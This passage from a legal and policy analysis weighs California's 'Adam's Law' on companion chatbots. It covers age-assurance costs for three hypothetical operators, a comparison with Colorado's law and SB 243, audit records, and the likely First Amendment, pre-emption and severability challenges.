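For comparison, the California Department of Justice estimated that, under its draft rules, operators with the largest possible user base would pay an average of $82,707 for age assurance and $5,490 for reporting in the first year. It said costs depend on how developed a company's existing systems are. An operator with no such systems could pay far more, as the first example shows.

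| | General assistant | Companion website | Romantic role-play service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in California | 10 million, of whom 9 million send a signal | 20,000, none with a signal | 100,000, none with a signal |
| Minors among them | 800,000 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| Cost of checking users without a signal | $825,000 | $16,500 | $74,000 |
| Adults sent to an identity check | 85,000 | 1,700 | 8,900 |
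| Adults under the content rules if it protects everyone | 9.2 million | 18,400 | 97,000 |
| Minors missed if it determines ages | 38,700 | 54 | 100 |
| Penalty ceiling for them, if negligent | $193.5 million | $270,000 | $500,000 |
| Penalty ceiling for them, if intentional | $580.5 million | $810,000 | $1.5 million |
| Better route | Determination | Protect-all | Determination, excluding minors |

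The ceilings assume one violation per missed minor, and the operator would owe nothing if its checks were reasonable.

**The general assistant.** This company offers apps and a website, and admits minors. Most of the minors it is estimated to miss have a device that reports an adult age. The estimate assumes this is true of 5% of minors with an age signal, but nobody can measure the real share before the signals start.

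The company already has to request the signal, so determining ages adds little to the data it holds about app users. For browser users, it would hold the result of a scan, and an outside company would briefly handle faces and some identity documents. Protecting everyone would avoid those checks but apply the content rules to 9.2 million adults, who could no longer get a direct answer about a rash. If the company lost $5 of business per adult each year as a result, it would lose $46 million a year, compared with $825,000 for the checks.

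The price of a scan hardly affects this choice, because checking ages would still be far cheaper than protecting everyone even if scans cost ten times as much. The chance of paying penalties for false signals matters more. Protecting everyone would become cheaper if the company expected to pay more than about $45 million a year in penalties, nearly a quarter of the negligence ceiling. That could happen if courts rejected the good-faith defence and treated reliance on typed ages as careless. Such rulings seem unlikely while the legislature requires developers to rely on typed ages.

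A two-person company runs the companion website, which offers friendly conversation without romance and has no app. The company earns an average of $3 a year from each adult user in California, or about $55,000 in total. Checking everyone's age would cost $16,500, and reporting would bring the total cost to about $22,000 by the Department's estimate, or 40% of that revenue.

If the company protects all users as minors, it pays nothing for age checks and holds no face images or identity documents that it could lose. Adults would lose the chatbot's memory and could use it for only two hours a day. If this drove away a fifth of the revenue, the company would lose about $11,000, half the cost of the checks. Checking ages becomes the better choice if the restrictions would cost more than 40% of revenue, which is plausible if customers mainly value a companion that remembers them. If checks cost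 half the assumed price, that threshold would fall to about 25%.

The company could also check only people who ask for the adult version. If a fifth of users asked, the checks and reporting would cost about $9,000. This would save $2,000 compared with protecting everyone, provided that the adults who asked were the ones who would otherwise have left. That saving would hardly pay for legal advice on a mixed design that no court has approved.

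The website still faces legal risk if it protects all users as minors. A faulty update that turned memory on for everyone could affect all 1,600 children, and the maximum penalty for negligence would be $8 million. The company should worry more about such an update than about the 54 minors a face scan would miss.

**The romantic role-play website** charges adults an average of $60 a year, or $5.8 million in total. The child protections would ban the romance its customers pay for, so it has to determine ages and keep minors out. The checks would cost a little over 1% of revenue.

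Its larger cost is losing customers who refuse to be scanned before a sexual conversation. If 30% of adults left, the service would lose about $1.7 million a year. Even then, protecting all users as minors would be the better choice only if the service kept more than 70% of its revenue without romance. A face scan that runs on the user's device could reduce refusals. The service should store any identity documents separately from its chat records, because a leak of both could ruin someone.

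Since the service excludes minors, it arguably owes no child protections to the 100 who get past its age checks, though that argument depends on the checks being adequate. If the service knowingly relied on an "I am over 18" button, a prosecutor could count all 3,000 minors and ask for up to $45 million, almost eight times its yearly California revenue. The cost estimate is also probably too low, because a service popular with people in their early twenties would send far more than 9% of its adults to the second check.

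### Operators that serve several states

According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine will take effect in 2027. An operator comparing them with Adam's Law needs to know whether each law requires it to determine users' ages, and whether the protections for minors apply only after it has done so.

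| | Adam's Law | Colorado's 2026 law | SB 243 during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the operator find out ages? | Yes, unless it protects everyone | Yes | No |
| When do protections for minors apply? | Unless the operator determines that the user is an adult | When the operator knows the user is a minor | When the operator knows the user is a minor |
| When do those protections start? | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

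Colorado's law requires operators to estimate the age of account holders and other users. The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) mentions no option to protect all users as minors instead. If the companion website had 3,000 users in Colorado, face scans and identity checks would cost about $2,500 at the assumed prices.

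In August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules that resemble California's in several ways. They reject self-declaration as the only evidence of age, forbid operators from making government identification the only method, and do not let operators treat an inconclusive result as proof that someone is an adult. Eichen and Leong expect that one well-designed system could satisfy both states.

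Colorado's draft requires operators to reassess users' ages based on what they say in conversation, while California's draft is unclear about how to treat unread chat logs. Signs that an operator may have ignored a minor include repeated mentions of a school grade and a date field that automatically fills in an adult's birth date. An operator that builds this reassessment for Colorado will find it hard to argue in a California court that it could not have noticed the same clues.

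Small operators get some help. Colorado would consider an operator's size and finances when judging whether its method is commercially reasonable, but the method's accuracy would have to match industry standards. The draft also lets operators assess a user's "digital footprint" from a verified email address, which could be cheaper than scanning faces.

These details may change. The state took comments until 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A revised draft of 6 October kept the January start, with a promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind future enforcement. The law itself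 may also become stricter, as parents want legislators to strengthen it next year, according to Wilson (2026) in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*.

Under SB 243, as it stands until the end of 2026, an operator's duties toward minors begin only when it knows a user is a minor. An operator that scans every American user's face to comply with Adam's Law will learn which users are minors in states with similar laws, and will owe them extra duties there. An operator that treats all Californians as minors and checks nobody elsewhere may avoid those duties. Adam's Law removes the incentive to avoid learning users' ages in California, but a national company may still have that incentive in other states.

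The general assistant would probably do best with one national system, since it could hardly defend recognising a 15-year-old as a minor in Los Angeles but not in Seattle. It should have the system ready by January for Colorado, six months before California's child protections begin.

All of these laws require self-harm protocols whichever route an operator takes, but the details vary. For example, ZwillGen notes that Georgia and Washington extend some of the duties to eating disorders, while Connecticut, Hawaii and Rhode Island extend some to violence against others.

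### What operators have announced

Companies appear to have announced little specific to Adam's Law, and they made their best-known changes before Newsom signed it. OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT comes closest to the determination route, though in California the company would also need to use the device signal. Because of Character.AI's bankruptcy, a buyer may have to decide whether to continue the company's ban on open-ended chats for minors in 2027.

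The public should learn more in July 2027, when the duty to publish policies begins.

### Records that show which route an operator follows

A published policy shows only what an operator intends to do. An auditor or prosecutor would need records of what happened to actual accounts.

| Subject | Determination route | Protect-all route |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The route chosen for each chatbot, with dates and reasons | The same |
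| App users | When the app requested each signal, the bracket it received and the settings it applied | The same, with any defaults it unlocked |
| Browser users | The method, software version, threshold, result and date of each check | The evidence of actual knowledge behind each unlocked default |
| Testing | Minors missed and adults wrongly flagged, by age, sex and ethnic group, after all checks | Tests on new accounts that the content rules and locked defaults work |
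| Corrections | Appeals, reports of minors and contradictory evidence, with the decisions | Requests to unlock defaults, with the decisions |
| Privacy | Proof that the operator and its suppliers deleted images and documents | The same, if adults can submit proof of age |
| Changes | Every change to thresholds, suppliers or settings | Every change to settings or content filters |

An operator that excludes minors should also record when it blocked an account and whether the same person could get back in by switching browsers. An operator that admits minors needs to have its risk assessments and, from 2028, the results of its interface tests with children and parents.

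Operators subject to audits must keep the documents an auditor needs until five years after the chatbot stops being available. This need not conflict with the draft rules on deleting age-check data. For example, an operator can delete a face scan but keep a record that the account passed it on 3 August at a threshold of 25.

Records can also be wrong, so a reviewer should open test accounts. On the determination route, the reviewer could enter a false adult birth date on the website and see whether the chatbot unlocks the adult version. On the protect-all route, the reviewer could use a new account to check that the chatbot doesn't remember the previous day's conversation and that it stops after an hour.

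## Whether the choice would survive in court

As of early December 2026, news coverage showed no lawsuit over Adam's Law, though a recent filing might not have made the news yet. Newsom signed AB 1709, a social media law, on the same day as Adam's Law. Meta, Google and TikTok filed three suits over AB 1709 in early November and want federal courts to block it before January, according to *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026).

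A challenge to Adam's Law would probably rest on the First Amendment. An adult who opens a companion chatbot in a browser may have to submit a face scan or a document, or accept rules written for children. An operator could make the same argument that NetChoice (2024) made in its complaint against SB 976, that a state may not impede adults' access to speech in order to control what minors see.

Courts use two main tests for laws that restrict speech. Strict scrutiny applies when a law targets speech because of its topic or message, and the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny applies when the law is neutral about content, and the state must show that it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

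### The Design Code offered a similar choice

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 covers online services that children are likely to use. It requires businesses to estimate the ages of child users with reasonable certainty or "apply the privacy and data protections afforded to children to all consumers". NetChoice sued before the law took effect. A federal district court blocked the whole law twice, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, overturned much of each injunction.

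The latest appeal, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, ended on 12 March 2026, when a unanimous panel lifted the injunction against the age-estimation clause. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the panel that the clause does not restrict content on its face. A business that would rather not estimate ages "may publish any content they would like" if it gives everyone the privacy protections. California had also offered evidence of ways to estimate age without collecting more data.

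NetChoice brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole instead of its effect on one company. It therefore had to show that the clause's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the lawful ones. The panel found that NetChoice had not built the record needed to show this. The panel did not declare the clause constitutional, and it suggested that the district court consider how the option of protecting everyone affects any burden on speech.

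That reasoning only partly helps Adam's Law. Both laws let a business avoid age checks, but the Design Code's alternative consists of privacy and data protections. The alternative in Adam's Law also includes 14 content rules that restrict what the operator's chatbot can write.

Adam's Law is also easier to challenge on its face. California argued that the Design Code could apply to ride-hailing, ticket sales and payment apps, where the connection to speech is weak. Adam's Law covers only products that hold conversations, so a challenger would have far fewer kinds of business to examine, and nearly all of them produce words.

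The same ruling kept the Design Code's limits on data use and dark patterns blocked because they were too vague. They relied on phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, which could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. A business might also have been liable for the reaction of a single child.

Adam's Law mostly avoids vagueness. Its data limits depend on what the service needs, its ban on dark patterns applies to particular safety controls, and it defines psychological harm by the effect on "a reasonable child". Some content rules are less precise. For example, an operator would struggle to say exactly when praise becomes "disproportionate to the context".

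The risk assessments may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against the Design Code's risk report requirement because preparing the reports required businesses to consider content. Testing a chatbot for psychological harm also requires the operator to judge what it writes. California could reply that the operator is testing its own product for specified harms, much as a toy maker would, but no court has considered that comparison for chatbots.

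Each side has presented the March ruling as a success. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* (2026) takes a similar view. Johnson, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the state, argues in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that NetChoice has largely failed. For Adam's Law, the count matters less than the fact that the sixth provision is the age-estimation clause.

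It is less clear whether the Design Code will be enforced. The law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* listed age estimation among the requirements that could now take effect. But Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California had previously agreed to pause enforcement when NetChoice renewed its challenge, and could do so again.

### The suits over SB 976

The litigation over SB 976 matters to chatbot operators because Adam's Law takes its age test from that law. The litigation also shows how courts distinguish rules on design from rules on content.

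In September 2025 a different Ninth Circuit panel decided NetChoice's appeal. Writing for the panel in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) said that California probably could not make platforms hide the number of likes on posts shown to minors, because the rule was content-based and the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. The panel upheld a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default, because it was content-neutral and passed intermediate scrutiny.

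The panel declined to decide whether SB 976's age checks were constitutional because the duty would not begin until 2027 and the Attorney General's rules were not yet known. The district court had thought that some methods might raise constitutional concerns while others, such as estimating age in the background, might not. A court could likewise find a challenge to the fallback in Adam's Law premature until the Attorney General's rules are final.

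The panel also held that NetChoice could not challenge the limits on personalised feeds on behalf of its members, because each company's feed works differently. Meta, TikTok and Google therefore filed their own suits in November 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025) reported.

On 5 August 2026, Judge Davila refused to block the limits in California's addictive-feeds law (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He found that the companies had not shown their feeds to be expressive, because their software predicts what will hold a user's attention and the result is "merely a mirror" of the user's own perceived interests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, explains that Davila saw a value judgement in content moderation, such as banning self-harm posts, but not in showing cat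 videos because the user will probably watch them.

Later that month Davila also refused to suspend the limits during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend them, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). In late November, Alajaji still listed SB 976 among the laws due to take effect on 1 January.

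The companies are challenging section 27001(a), which contains the test that Adam's Law borrows. Even if the companies win, chatbot operators could probably still use the test, because an injunction would stop California from enforcing the section against those companies' feeds but would not remove the words that Adam's Law refers to. A ruling that the age checks themselves violate the First Amendment would damage the fallback much more.

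### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

California's most useful precedent from the US Supreme Court is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages through government identification or transaction records. It applied intermediate scrutiny and treated the burden on adults as incidental to keeping minors away from material that is obscene for them. Smith quotes the Court's statement that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification".

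*Paxton* fits the romantic role-play service from the earlier cost comparison well if its conversations are sexually explicit, but it fits a general assistant poorly because minors have a right to read most of what an assistant writes. Adam's Law also restricts much speech that is not obscene even for a 12-year-old, such as flattery or a chatbot's claim to have feelings. Smith's panel also read *Paxton* narrowly, noting that the Court did not discuss age estimation in general, especially when users can get access without passing a check.

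Other courts may read it more broadly. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which does not cover California, ruled for Ohio in a dispute over a law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis criticise the decision and warn that age checks are spreading well beyond pornography.

### The Digital Age Assurance Act

Alajaji's November list also included the Digital Age Assurance Act. An adult would struggle to show that the Act seriously burdens speech, because it requires no face scan or document. Developers might have a better claim, since the Act makes them request information they may not want.

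A successful challenge could leave adults worse off. If a court blocked the Act, chatbot operators would lose the device signal and might have to use the fallback for app users as well as browser users. More adults would then face scans and document checks.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

If a chatbot's replies are not protected speech, the state has much more freedom to regulate them. Davila's reasoning offers some support for the view that they are not protected. Also, a language model works by prediction, and no employee chooses the words of a particular reply, so the operator of a companion chatbot may not be expressing anything when the chatbot writes "I missed you".

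The comparison has limits, because Davila was deciding whether a company expresses itself by arranging other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces new sentences. Its developer also makes value judgements about how it should behave, such as whether it may discuss suicide or play a romantic partner. These judgements resemble the content moderation that Davila distinguished from personalised feeds.

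The First Amendment protects people who want to receive information as well as those who provide it, so users have rights of their own regardless of the operator's legal position. An adult who asks a chatbot about a rash or writes a love story with it has an interest in the response, even if the software isn't expressing a message of its own.

In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights. California courts do not have to follow her decision.

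### Does protecting everyone make age checks voluntary?

California would argue that Adam's Law doesn't force anyone to check ages, because an operator that objects to face scans can protect all users as minors instead, and adults who don't want those protections can use another chatbot. The March ruling on the Design Code supports this argument, since the panel thought the opt-out might reduce any burden on speech.

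A challenger could answer that adults bear the consequences of the operator's choice. If the operator protects all users as minors, no adult can have a romantic conversation with its chatbot. If it determines ages, a browser user has to pass an age check first. The state has therefore restricted speech under both options.

How much this matters depends on the product. An app operator can get most users' ages from the device signal at little cost, so it can hardly claim that the law pushed it into restricting adults. Age checks would be so expensive for the small companion website in the earlier example that applying the content rules to everyone looks less like a free choice.

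### Rules on design and rules on content

A court would probably examine the child protections one by one, as the Ninth Circuit did with SB 976's default settings.

| Part of Adam's Law | Likely treatment | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off, and limits on time | Intermediate scrutiny at most | Private accounts by default survived; Davila refused to block a one-hour default limit on feeds |
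| Push notifications off | Uncertain | The district court blocked SB 976's limits on notifications, and California did not appeal |
| Repeated AI notices | Depends on whether the court sees them as plain factual disclosures | NetChoice is challenging mental health warnings on social media |
| Bans on romance, flattery and claims of feelings | Strict scrutiny, if the output is protected speech | The ban on showing like counts failed |
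| Ban on obscene matter | Likely to survive | The First Amendment does not protect obscenity |

No court has applied these tests to Adam's Law, so the table's predictions are based on rulings about social media. The like-count ruling is a warning for the state because a rule about a setting that seems to concern design can still count as a rule on content.

The AI notices are easier to defend than the warnings in the table because nobody disputes that a chatbot is an AI system. A warning about mental health takes a position on disputed research. According to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, NetChoice objects that the state is forcing platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government.

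The bans on romance and claims of feelings are the hardest to defend when applied to adults, because they depend directly on what the chatbot writes. The state's interest in protecting children hardly applies to a user known to be 45. For children, California can point to a compelling interest in preventing emotional dependence and self-harm, but it would still have to show that less restrictive measures, such as warnings or parental controls, would not be enough.

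A challenger might also attack the definition of a companion chatbot. The exclusion for video game bots depends partly on what they can discuss, which looks like a distinction based on topic. A court that agreed might apply strict scrutiny to more of the law. California could respond that most of the definition concerns how a chatbot works, including its ability to sustain a relationship, whatever the conversation is about.

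On balance, the choice between checking ages and protecting everyone as minors is more likely to survive in court than the content rules it extends to adults. The device signal and the time limits burden speech only slightly. The legal case for age checks in browsers will depend on how intrusive the final rules are.

### Federal pre-emption

No court has decided whether federal law overrides Adam's Law. According to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*, the suits over AB 1709 also rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content provided by others. That argument is weaker for a chatbot that writes its own replies. In the Design Code case, the district court thought NetChoice was unlikely to succeed under Section 230 or the federal children's privacy law, partly because the parties had argued those points only briefly.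 Under Section 21818, Adam's Law does not require operators to violate federal law. This would resolve a direct conflict, but it would not keep the law in force if Congress barred states from regulating chatbots.

### What would remain if a court struck down part of the law

Section 4 of the act makes its provisions severable, so the rest should stand if a court invalidates one part. Smith explains that under California law, such a clause creates only a presumption. The remaining text must still make sense and work without the invalid part, and the legislature must be found to have preferred it to no law at all. The consequences below are readings of the statute that no court has tested.

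If a court struck down the age test borrowed from SB 976, operators could still use the device signal. But a company that offers its chatbot only on a website would have no way to determine ages under section 21811, and would apparently have to protect all its users as minors. Adults would avoid the face scan but lose the unrestricted version. A court worried about adults' speech might therefore prefer to limit the methods of checking age and leave in place the fallback of protecting everyone as a minor.

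Without the content rules, the crisis protocol, locked defaults, AI notices, parental controls and data limits would remain. Protecting all users as minors would then be much closer to the Design Code's alternative, which would make the choice easier to defend. That option would also appeal to many more operators, including the operator of the general assistant in the earlier comparison.

A court could rule more narrowly because the severability clause also covers individual "applications" of a provision. The court could exempt operators from the content rules for users they know to be adults and keep the rules for everyone else. Adults whose age the operator doesn't know would still have to prove it to avoid those rules, so this ruling would not satisfy someone who objects to the age checks themselves.

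If a court struck down only the option to protect all users as minors, every operator would have to determine its users' ages. The bill's March version contained only that duty, which suggests that the legislature would have accepted it alone. But California could no longer argue that age checks are voluntary, so the duty would be more vulnerable to the next challenge.

A separate section of the act deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. If a court struck down the whole new chapter but left that deletion in force, children would have fewer protections than they had in 2026. The legislature plainly did not want that result, so a court would have good reason to treat the deletion as inseparable from the new chapter and restore the old duties, which gave companies an incentive not to ask users' ages.
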